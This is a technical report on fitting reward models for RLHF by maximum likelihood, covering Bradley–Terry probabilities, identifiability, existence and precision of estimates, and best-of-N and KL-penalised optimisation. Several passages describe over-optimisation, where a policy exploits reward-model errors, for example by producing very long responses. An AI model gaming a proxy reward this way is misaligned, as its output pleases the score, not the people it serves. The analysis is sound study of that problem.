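# Maximum likelihood reward models: their statistical guarantees and what happens to them when the reward is optimised

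## How a reward model is fitted and then used

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people like the response. Developers of language models fit reward models to comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and records the better one. They usually do this by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the recorded judgements are most probable. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

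The fitted function stands in for a person because people are too slow to score all of an agent's practice, which can last hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network fitted to their judgements scored everything else. The human feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. Christiano and colleagues also found that, in some domains, comparing clips was easier for people than giving them absolute scores. For language, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

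### The pipeline in InstructGPT

The best-documented early use of a reward model to train a language model is InstructGPT. OpenAI built it from its GPT-3 model and later reused the methods for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which had three steps and involved a team of about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. The result was a first policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt.
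2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted a reward model with six billion parameters to these comparisons.
3. On 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher scores.

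The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. No scoring rule could reproduce every label, so any model of their judgements has to predict probabilities.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Checkable answers do not need a reward model, so human comparisons matter most for qualities that nobody knows how to check with a program, such as tone and style. A single stage can also combine rewards from checkable answers with rewards from human preferences. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 uses both.

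### From a reward to a probability

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into the probability of a preference. Each response has a strength, exp r(x, y), and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) leaves an expression in the difference of the rewards alone:

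P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function σ is the logistic function, so a reward difference of 0 gives a 50% probability that a person prefers the first response, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds that the person prefers the first response. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

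Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting their scores so that the responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

The formula is a rough assumption about how people choose. It implies that a person will almost never pick the worse response if the gap in reward is large enough. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes at some constant rate however large the gap, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random when fitting their model.

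### Likelihood and cross-entropy

Suppose there are n comparisons, and that the reward depends on a parameter θ. For comparison i, let cᵢ be 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if the second. Let pᵢ(θ) be the Bradley–Terry probability that the first wins. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per comparison, pᵢ(θ) where the first response won and 1 − pᵢ(θ) where it lost. Taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood:

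ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [cᵢ log pᵢ(θ) + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ(θ))]

The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ that makes this largest.

Machine learning papers usually describe the same step as minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed outcome. For one comparison, it is −[cᵢ log pᵢ(θ) + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ(θ))]. The sum over all comparisons is −ℓ(θ), so minimising it is the same as maximising ℓ(θ), and every theorem about maximum likelihood applies to the cross-entropy fit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) therefore use the two names interchangeably in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

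The loss for one comparison is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when the winner scores 3 lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the total.

The independence assumption is questionable because the 36 comparisons within one ranking of nine responses share a prompt, a contractor and the same nine texts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They stopped the overfitting by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses.

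### One pair by hand

Take a single prompt and two responses, A and B. A hundred people compare them, and 60 prefer A. The only unknown is the reward difference Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B), and the log-likelihood is

ℓ(Δ) = 60 log σ(Δ) + 40 log(1 − σ(Δ))

Its derivative is 60(1 − σ(Δ)) − 40σ(Δ), or 60 − 100σ(Δ). Setting this to zero gives σ(Δ) = 0.6, so the fitted probability equals the observed share, and

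Δ = ln(60/40) = 0.405

At this value the average loss per comparison is 0.673. A coin flip (Δ = 0) gives 0.693, which is only slightly worse, because most of the loss comes from people disagreeing, and no choice of Δ removes that. Overstating the difference at Δ = 1 raises the average loss to 0.713, which is worse than a coin flip.

The logarithm is essential. Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the observed labels is a different problem from maximising their average log-probability. For this pair, the sum of the probabilities is 60p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 20p, which is largest at p = 1. Maximising it would therefore push the reward difference to infinity, even though the labels split 60–40.

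### A reward that is linear in features

With one judgement per pair, the calculation above would also return an infinite difference, in favour of whichever response won. A useful reward model has to pool evidence across prompts, and it does so through shared features. Let φ(x, y) be a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and let the reward be their weighted sum, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). The difference between the two rewards is then θ·z, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(θ·z). This is logistic regression with the entries of z as the predictors, the label c as the outcome and no intercept.

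An invented example with d = 2: the features are the number of factual errors and the length in hundreds of words. Response y₁ has one error and 300 words, and y₂ has no errors and 100 words, so z = (1, 2). If the fitted weights are −1 per error and +0.2 per hundred words, then θ·z = −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ is σ(−0.6), about 35%. At the maximum of the likelihood the prediction errors balance in each feature:

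Σᵢ (cᵢ − σ(θ̂·zᵢ)) zᵢ = 0

With one pair, the fitted probability matched the observed share, but here the match holds only on average and only for the features in the list.

In practice, developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a single linear layer that returns one number. The input to that layer serves as the feature vector φ(x, y), so nobody writes the features by hand. Liu and colleagues give the vector's length as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed in their analysis and estimate only θ, but they acknowledge that InstructGPT's training also adjusted φ. Their linear theorems therefore describe a simplified version of what developers do.

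### Two ways of using the fit

Write r̂(x, y) for the fitted reward and π_ref for the reference policy, typically the one trained by imitation before any reward model enters.

Best-of-N selection leaves the language model alone. For each prompt, draw N responses from π_ref, score them all with r̂ and keep the top one. The procedure still defines a new policy, and there is an exact expression for how far it has moved from π_ref. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's responses of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Give each response a position u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. For a single draw u is uniform. For the best of N draws its density is N·u^(N−1), assuming no ties. The log ratio of the two densities is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N under the second density, so

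KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, N = 16 gives a distance of 1.8 and N = 1,000 gives 5.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to N = 60,000, which gives 10.0. The distance grows only with the logarithm of N, while the amount of text generated grows in proportion to N.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's own parameters. In each round the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, r̂ scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The standard objective is the expected fitted reward minus a KL penalty:

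J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Here x comes from the distribution of prompts, y comes from π, and the weight τ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. If the new policy gives a response 20 times its probability under π_ref, the penalty subtracts τ·ln 20, about 3τ, from that response's reward. A large τ keeps the policy near π_ref. With τ = 0, the best policy returns the highest-scoring response to every prompt, which is the greedy policy that Zhu and colleagues analyse.

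Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a more specific purpose, which is to keep the policy's output close to the samples the reward model was trained on.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | prompt, response |
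| φ(x, y) | features of a prompt and response |
| z | feature difference between the two responses in a comparison |
| θ, θ*, θ̂ | parameter of the reward; its true value; its maximum likelihood estimate |
| d | number of features |
| n | number of comparisons |
| N | number of responses drawn in best-of-N |
| π, π_ref | policy, reference policy |
| τ | weight of the KL penalty |

The literature uses different letters from this report, and some have conflicting meanings. Zhu and colleagues write s and a for prompt and response. Liu and colleagues call the reward parameter η. The penalty weight is β in Lambert and in Ouyang and colleagues. Lambert also uses θ* for the fitted value, whereas here it always means the true value. Gao and colleagues use d for the square root of the KL divergence.

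### The distribution of the data and the distribution of use

Statisticians can prove that, under stated conditions, θ̂ approaches θ* as n grows, and can calculate how fast. Those results measure closeness on the distribution of prompts and responses that people compared. In InstructGPT, most of these responses came from policies trained by imitation, and some from policies already optimised against a reward model. But r̂ is used to score the responses of a policy during optimisation, which makes the policy produce more of the responses that r̂ scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The question is how much of a guarantee proved for the compared responses still holds for the responses of the optimised policy.

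Suppose the invented weight above of +0.2 per hundred words was fitted to comparisons of responses between 50 and 300 words long. Optimisation might then lead the policy to produce responses of 3,000 words. Length alone would add 6 to the score, enough to outweigh five factual errors. If the true reward is linear in length, the only danger is the estimation error in the 0.2, which a response of this length multiplies by thirty. If readers prefer somewhat longer responses but dislike very long ones, the score is wrong even if the weight was estimated precisely, and more comparisons of short responses would not reveal the error.

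## When the fit converges to the true reward

An estimate is consistent if it converges to its target as the data grow. Whether the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ converges to the true parameter θ* depends on both how people judge responses and which responses they compare. To prove convergence, we first find which rewards minimise the loss a model would have with unlimited data, then account for the finite size of real samples.

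### The loss with unlimited data

Suppose that prompts and pairs of responses come from a fixed distribution. For a given pair, let p* be the true probability that a person prefers the first response, and let p be the model's probability for the same event. The expected cross-entropy is

−p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

Adding and subtracting the same expression with p* inside the logarithms splits it into two parts:

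Entropy: −p* log p* − (1 − p*) log(1 − p*)

KL divergence: p* log(p*/p) + (1 − p*) log[(1 − p*)/(1 − p)]

The entropy does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. For the pair that split 60–40, the entropy is 0.673, and a model that predicts 50–50 adds a divergence of 0.020 to the loss.

Averaged over pairs, the expected loss is the average entropy plus the average divergence. If some parameter value makes the divergence zero on every pair, the minimisers are exactly the values that reproduce the true probabilities on the pairs the distribution produces. Other pairs do not enter the average, so two minimisers can disagree about them. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) assumes that the comparisons cover every possible response, and in its version of this result the fitted reward is unique up to a constant.

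A parameter value with zero divergence exists only if the model is well-specified. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators under which it is. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. For every pair of responses, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. If that difference were Gaussian, the preference probability would be the normal distribution function of the reward difference (Thurstone's model of 1927), and a logistic fit would converge to something other than the true reward.

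### From probabilities to rewards

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two reward functions that give the same preference probability for a pair also give the same reward difference. With a linear reward, θ reproduces the true probabilities if and only if (θ − θ*)·z = 0 for every feature difference z that the distribution produces. θ* is the only solution if these differences span all d dimensions. Otherwise, θ can move in any direction orthogonal to all of them without changing the loss.

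The two invented features from before are the number of errors and the length in hundreds of words. If the longer response in every compared pair has one extra error for each extra 200 words, every z is a multiple of (1, 2). The weights −1 and +0.2 give a reward difference of −0.6 for z = (1, 2), as do the weights −0.6 and 0, and the weights 0 and −0.3. All three sets of weights therefore fit the comparisons equally well, however many comparisons there are. But removing two errors without changing the length raises the reward by 2 under the first set, 1.2 under the second and 0 under the third.

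Zhu and colleagues make θ* identifiable by assuming that its entries sum to zero. This removes one direction, in which all the weights rise together. With thousands of features, the comparisons may leave many other directions undetermined. The squared error in their convergence result is the average of [(θ̂ − θ*)·z]² over the compared pairs. It measures error only in the reward differences that people were asked to judge, so a mistake along a direction in which no compared pair differed adds nothing to it.

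### From unlimited data to a sample

For any θ fixed in advance, the law of large numbers makes the average loss on the sample approach the expected loss. But nobody fixes θ̂ in advance. The fit selects it for its low loss on the sample, and some of that may be luck. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence, meaning that with enough data the two losses lie within a small ε of each other at every θ simultaneously. Then

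expected loss of θ̂ ≤ sample loss of θ̂ + ε ≤ sample loss of θ* + ε ≤ expected loss of θ* + 2ε

The middle step holds because θ̂ minimises the sample loss. If θ* is the unique minimiser of the expected loss, every θ outside a small ball around θ* has an expected loss higher than that of θ* by at least some fixed gap. Once 2ε falls below that gap, θ̂ must be inside the ball. Since the ball can be as small as we like, θ̂ converges to θ*.

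Uniform convergence holds if the parameter set and the features are bounded, as Zhu and colleagues assume. The loss on one comparison changes by at most the length of z when θ moves by one unit, so if the sample and expected losses are close on a fine grid of parameter values, they are close everywhere. For a linear reward, convexity can replace the bound on θ. The sample loss is convex in θ, so if it is higher everywhere on the surface of a ball around θ* than at θ*, it is also higher everywhere outside the ball.

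The loss is not convex in a neural network's weights. Sun and colleagues prove convergence for a network that takes a fixed, known embedding φ(x, y) and returns a score. The true reward has to be a sufficiently smooth function of that embedding, and training has to come close to the lowest loss the network family can reach. Under these conditions the fitted probabilities converge, and so do the reward differences over most of the embedding space. The bound on the error in a reward difference contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], where p lies between the true and fitted probabilities. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 when p is 0.99, which is why Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

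### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward changes no preference probability, because both responses in a comparison share the prompt. Comparisons therefore determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant, which can differ between prompts. In a linear model, any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, cancels out of z. In a neural network, the initial weights and the course of training determine which f(x) the fitted reward includes.

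*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

The unit of the reward also comes from an assumption. Liu and colleagues describe models in which the probability is σ(β[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]), where β measures how reliably an annotator follows the reward. If all annotators share one β, the likelihood depends only on the product βr, and the Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. A group of annotators with twice the β of another group would therefore produce a fitted reward with differences twice as large, even if both groups valued the responses in the same way.

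### Uses that depend on the level of the score

Choosing among responses to one prompt is safe. Best-of-N selection returns the same response whatever f(x) is, and so does the greedy policy. The KL-penalised optimum is also unaffected, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows in the course of deriving a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty is

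π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to x. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(f(x)/τ). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, rewards of 0.405 and 0 produce a 60–40 policy, and so do rewards of 10.405 and 10.

The unit does matter here, because the optimum depends on r/τ. Doubling every reward difference has the same effect as halving τ. An offset can make the optimum harder to reach by raising the variance of the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions that earlier work addressed this by subtracting the score of a human-written response to the same prompt.

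Scores cannot be reliably compared across prompts. If a response to a tax question scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the gap includes f(tax question) − f(poem request), about which the data contain no information. For the same reason, a rule that blocks every response scoring below 0 can be strict on one prompt and lax on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives safety gating and routing (deciding which model should handle a request) as examples, and recommends a separate calibration step that turns scores into probabilities. That step needs another kind of data, such as judgements of single responses as acceptable or unacceptable, because further comparisons within prompts give no information about f(x).

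Combining reward models by taking the lowest score for each response can give an arbitrary result. Suppose one model scores A at 2 and B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. The minimum scores are tied. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the minimum now favours A by 2. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that medians and minima across reward models are meaningless for this reason. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores towards a common centre. Averaging avoids the problem when comparing responses to the same prompt, because each model's offset depends only on the prompt and so shifts every response's average equally.

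Non-linear transformations of the reward are also sensitive to f(x). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies log σ to the reward so that improving an already good response earns little. It first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes f(x). The transformed score is then the logarithm of the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference. The reference score was that of a stock refusal for harmlessness, and the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses for helpfulness.

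Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true for best-of-N selection, but the KL-penalised optimum also depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards. Wang and colleagues' transformation is designed to change that optimum while preserving the order of responses within each prompt.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would determine f(x) up to one overall constant, if they linked all the prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. Under their assumptions, responses to different prompts also differ more in reward on average, so annotators label them correctly more often. However, their error bound is worst for pairs in which one response is much more likely to be preferred. It is also somewhat unclear what a person means by preferring a good poem to a correct answer about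 tax.

### Responses that nobody compared with each other

The freedom to choose f(x) is a case of a more general problem. Suppose each response is a point in a graph, and two points are joined if people compared those responses. If the graph has separate pieces, one can raise all the scores in one piece by the same amount without changing the probability of any comparison in the data. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of such data can rank items in different pieces against each other. When people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's responses form one or more separate pieces.

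This is the spanning condition for a model in which each response has its own free score. Such a model has one feature per response, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, so each z has a single 1 and a single −1. The graph is connected exactly when these differences span every direction except the one that raises all scores equally. In that case, Zhu and colleagues' requirement that the weights sum to zero removes the only remaining freedom.

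Shared features can put responses on a common scale even when no chain of comparisons connects them. If people compare short responses only with short ones and long responses only with long ones, a model that fits a separate score to each response has no common scale for the two groups. If the reward is instead linear in length, the comparisons among short responses determine a weight on length, which also fixes the difference in reward between a short response and a long one. This common scale depends on the assumption of linearity, which the data can't test between the two groups because they contain no comparisons between them.

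### When a finite estimate exists

Identification concerns unlimited data. On a finite sample, the likelihood may have no maximum, because it keeps rising as some score goes to infinity. Ford showed in 1957 that, with free scores, a maximum exists if and only if, for every division of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

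To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no member of a group has ever lost to an outsider. Raising all the group's scores by t makes each of its wins over outsiders more probable and doesn't change the probabilities of comparisons within the group or among the outsiders. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as t grows, so it has no maximum. If the group was never compared with outsiders, the likelihood doesn't change with t, so there is no unique maximum.

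The condition is also sufficient. If the differences between scores grow without bound, the items separate into a high group and a low group that move ever further apart. By assumption, some item in the low group has beaten one in the high group. The probability of that result falls to zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole dataset, so the maximum lies at finite scores. It is unique once we fix the overall level of the scores, because the log-likelihood is strictly concave in the score differences when the comparison graph is connected, as it is here.

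If we add a new response C to the pair that split 60–40 and one person compares it with A, C's fitted score is plus or minus infinity, as for any pair with a single judgement. The score would still be infinite after a hundred comparisons if they all went the same way, whereas one win and one loss against A would give C the same score as A. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the symptom as fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

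Reward-model data almost never satisfy Ford's condition. Sun and colleagues describe the typical dataset as having half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears once and every winner is undefeated. A full ranking of nine responses provides 36 comparisons but also fails the condition, because the top response never loses. Free scores work much better for ranking language models. In the Chatbot Arena data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each.

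Shared features make a finite estimate possible under a similar condition, familiar from logistic regression. If the feature differences span the parameter space, a finite estimate exists unless some non-zero set of weights scores every winner at least as high as the response it beat. When there are few features, contradictory labels on similar pairs usually rule out such weights. A large network trained on pairs that people labelled only once may be able to score every winner above the response it beat. Multiplying its scores by any number above 1 would then lower the loss further, so the size of the fitted rewards would depend on when training stopped.

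Restricting θ to a closed, bounded set guarantees that a maximum exists. But the data still don't show how much better an undefeated response is than the others, so its score rises until it reaches the bound. Bong and Rinaldo also object that in many applications nobody knows a suitable bound in advance.

The difficulty disappears with a fixed number of items and unlimited comparisons. If every pair on a connected graph is compared repeatedly, each item in a pair eventually beats the other at least once. The chance that ten comparisons all go the same way is 0.6% when one item's true probability of winning is 60%, and rises to 60% when that probability is 95%. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) uses a bound of this kind, which shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons per pair, to show that a unique finite estimate exists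 with high probability.

### Growing numbers of items

Reward modelling adds new responses along with new comparisons, so a proof that holds the number of items fixed is of limited use. In 1999 Simons and Yao studied the case where each item has its own unconstrained score, the number of items d grows, and every pair is compared the same number of times. They had to limit M, the ratio of the largest strength exp r to the smallest. According to Bong and Rinaldo, their argument shows that the estimate is finite with probability approaching 1 if M grows more slowly than d/log d.

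Bong and Rinaldo generalise this to any pattern of comparisons. They show that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d if the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information is at least 2 log d/n. The Fisher information is the matrix that measures how much information the data contain about each direction of the parameter. For example, comparing every pair among 1,000 responses once takes 499,500 comparisons. By their bounds, Ford's condition then fails with probability at most about 6%, as long as the best and worst responses differ by no more than about 3.5 in reward. At that gap, the better one wins 97% of the time.

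Comparing every pair is unrealistic, and later work allows sparse graphs. Han and colleagues (2020) assume each pair is compared with probability q, which may shrink as d grows, provided it stays well above log d/d. Roughly, each item must be compared with somewhat more than log d others, because a random graph with fewer connections per item tends to be disconnected. M must then grow more slowly than dq/log d.

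For d responses, Sun and colleagues put the minimum number of comparisons on the order of d log d, and say the best known method needs on the order of d (log d)³. Bong and Rinaldo cite a 2019 result by Chen and colleagues showing that the average squared error goes to zero with on the order of d log d comparisons, if the reward gaps stay bounded. A typical preference dataset has far fewer comparisons than either figure. For 100,000 responses, d log d is about 1.15 million, while comparing each response once gives 50,000 comparisons.

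Liu and colleagues cite Simons and Yao, Han and colleagues, and several papers from 2023 to 2025 for the large-sample distribution of these estimates. They also point out that ranking theory concerns a fixed collection of items with fixed scores, whereas in RLHF a language model keeps generating new responses. A new response is not in the comparison graph, so its score depends entirely on the features it shares with responses that people did compare.

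## How precise the fit is

Consistency describes how θ̂ behaves as the number of comparisons grows without bound, but developers have only finitely many. With n comparisons, the typical distance between θ̂ and θ* depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks around θ*, which the Fisher information measures.

### The information in one comparison

Take a comparison with feature difference z, and let p = σ(θ*·z) be the probability that the first response wins. The gradient of the log-likelihood at θ* is (c − p)z, where the label c is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The term c − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), so the covariance matrix of the gradient is

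I(z) = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

This is the Fisher information of the comparison. Differentiating the log-likelihood gradient again gives the same matrix with a minus sign, so it's also the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. When the loss is flat, very different parameter values fit the label almost equally well.

Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a comparison is informative when its feature difference z is large and its outcome is not nearly certain. In a linear model these conditions conflict, because a larger z pushes the choice probability p towards 0 or 1. With a single feature of weight θ, the reward difference is m = θz and the information about θ is m²p(1 − p)/θ². Leaving out the constant 1/θ², this is 0.04 at m = 0.4, 0.44 at m = 2.4 and 0.17 at m = 5. It peaks at m = 2.4, where people choose the better response 92% of the time. A pair with identical features provides no information, however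 many people compare it.

### Asymptotic normality and efficiency

At the maximum of the likelihood the gradients sum to zero. Expanding that condition to first order around θ* gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ [n I(θ*)]⁻¹ Σᵢ (cᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ

where I(θ*) is the average of I(z) over the compared pairs. The sum has mean zero and covariance n I(θ*), and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal for large n. Therefore

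√n (θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, I(θ*)⁻¹)

This result requires a well-specified model, independent comparisons, bounded features, and a θ* in the interior of the parameter set. The number of features d must stay fixed while n grows. I(θ*) must also be invertible, which is the same spanning condition that identification requires.

Under the same conditions θ̂ is efficient, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance in any direction. Regularity excludes tricks such as rounding small weights to zero, which improves the estimate if the true weight is exactly zero but worsens it if the true weight is slightly different. Efficiency is a relative guarantee, since θ̂ uses all the information in the comparisons but they may contain very little.

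The estimated reward difference is v·θ̂, where v is the difference between two feature vectors. Its standard error is √(vᵀ I(θ*)⁻¹ v / n), and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true difference extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

### A hundred comparisons of one pair

For the pair that split 60–40, the estimated reward difference was 0.405. Its standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.81, or from 50.1% to 69% as a probability. The interval only just excludes an even split, so a hundred people's judgements are barely enough to establish which response is better.

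If 99 of the 100 prefer A, the estimate is ln 99 = 4.60, with a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.99 × 0.01) = 1.0, and the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.6. The direction is certain, but the standard error is five times as large as in the first case, and reducing it to 0.20 would take about 2,400 comparisons. The reward difference is less precise even though the probability (standard error 1 percentage point instead of 5) is more precise, because near 100% a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in reward.

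The normal approximation is also poor here, since the estimate depends on a single dissenting vote. If the true probability is 99%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 voters dissents, which makes the estimate infinite.

### Low loss with a large reward error

Suppose the true reward difference for a pair is 5 and the model fits it as 8. The true probability is 0.9933 and the fitted one is 0.9997. The extra expected loss is the KL divergence between them:

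0.9933 ln(0.9933/0.9997) + 0.0067 ln(0.0067/0.0003) = 0.014

Fitting a true reward difference of 5 as 8 raises the expected loss per judgement by about 0.014 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Fitting a true difference of 0 as 3 raises it by 0.86 nats, about 60 times as much. Telling the fits of 5 and 8 apart by their loss on held-out data, at two standard errors, would take roughly 1,300 judgements of pairs whose true difference is 5.

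Best-of-N selection still picks the same one of the two responses despite the error, but in the KL-penalised optimum with τ = 1, the error multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 20.

### A bound for any number of comparisons

Asymptotic normality does not specify how large n has to be. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that applies at every n. Let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over the compared pairs, let L bound the length of the feature vectors, and let B bound the length of θ. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

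√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ (C/γ) √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

where C is a universal constant and γ is a lower bound on p(1 − p). If Σ is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, at the cost of an extra term on the right.

The proof uses the fact that the loss curves upwards in every direction at least γ times as strongly as the quadratic form Σ. Since the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, the distance between them is at most 1/γ times the size of the loss gradient at θ*. That gradient is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size, suitably scaled by Σ, is of order √(d/n).

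The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward difference over the compared pairs. It can be small even if θ̂ is far from θ* in directions where those pairs hardly differ. For any other feature difference v, the error in the reward difference is at most √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) times the left-hand side.

This factor can vary a lot between pairs of responses. Suppose the two features are again errors and hundreds of words, and that the differences in each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so longer responses usually contain more errors. The factor is 1.0 when one response has one more error and 100 more words than the other, and 4.5 when it has one more error and 100 fewer words. With 1,000 comparisons, all close to 50–50, the standard errors of the two reward differences are 0.06 and 0.28.

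The constant γ shrinks quickly as rewards get larger. In the statement of the result, it is 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which is 0.105 for LB = 2 and 0.0066 for LB = 5. Because the bound contains 1/γ, the same guarantee requires about 250 times as many comparisons at LB = 5 as at LB = 2. The proof uses 2LB in place of LB, since two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions. This lowers γ to 0.018 and 0.000045, respectively.

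With constants like these, the bound is most useful for its dependence on d and n. The Fisher information gives a more realistic estimate of the error. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the large-sample root-mean-square error over the compared pairs is at least √(4d/n). With 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, and 100,000 comparisons, this is 0.40, about the same as the reward difference in the 60–40 pair.

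Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with n from 10 to 500, repeating each size 100 times. They used an example built so that the policy maximising the fitted reward would still do badly. The error in the Σ norm shrank as predicted.

### Full rankings and split pairs

InstructGPT's researchers split each ranking into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking. The top response is chosen from all K responses with probability equal to its share of their total strength, the second is chosen from the remaining K − 1 in the same way, and so on. Maximising the product of these probabilities is true maximum likelihood for rankings.

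Zhu and colleagues show that both methods are consistent under this model. Splitting works because the Plackett–Luce probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so the expected gradient is zero at θ* for every pair. But only the full-ranking likelihood is efficient. The large-sample variance of the split estimate is a "sandwich":

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H is the expected curvature of the split loss for one ranking, and G is the covariance of its gradient. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, because a response that beats one rival has probably beaten others. If the pairs were independent, G would equal H and the sandwich H⁻¹GH⁻¹ would simplify to H⁻¹.

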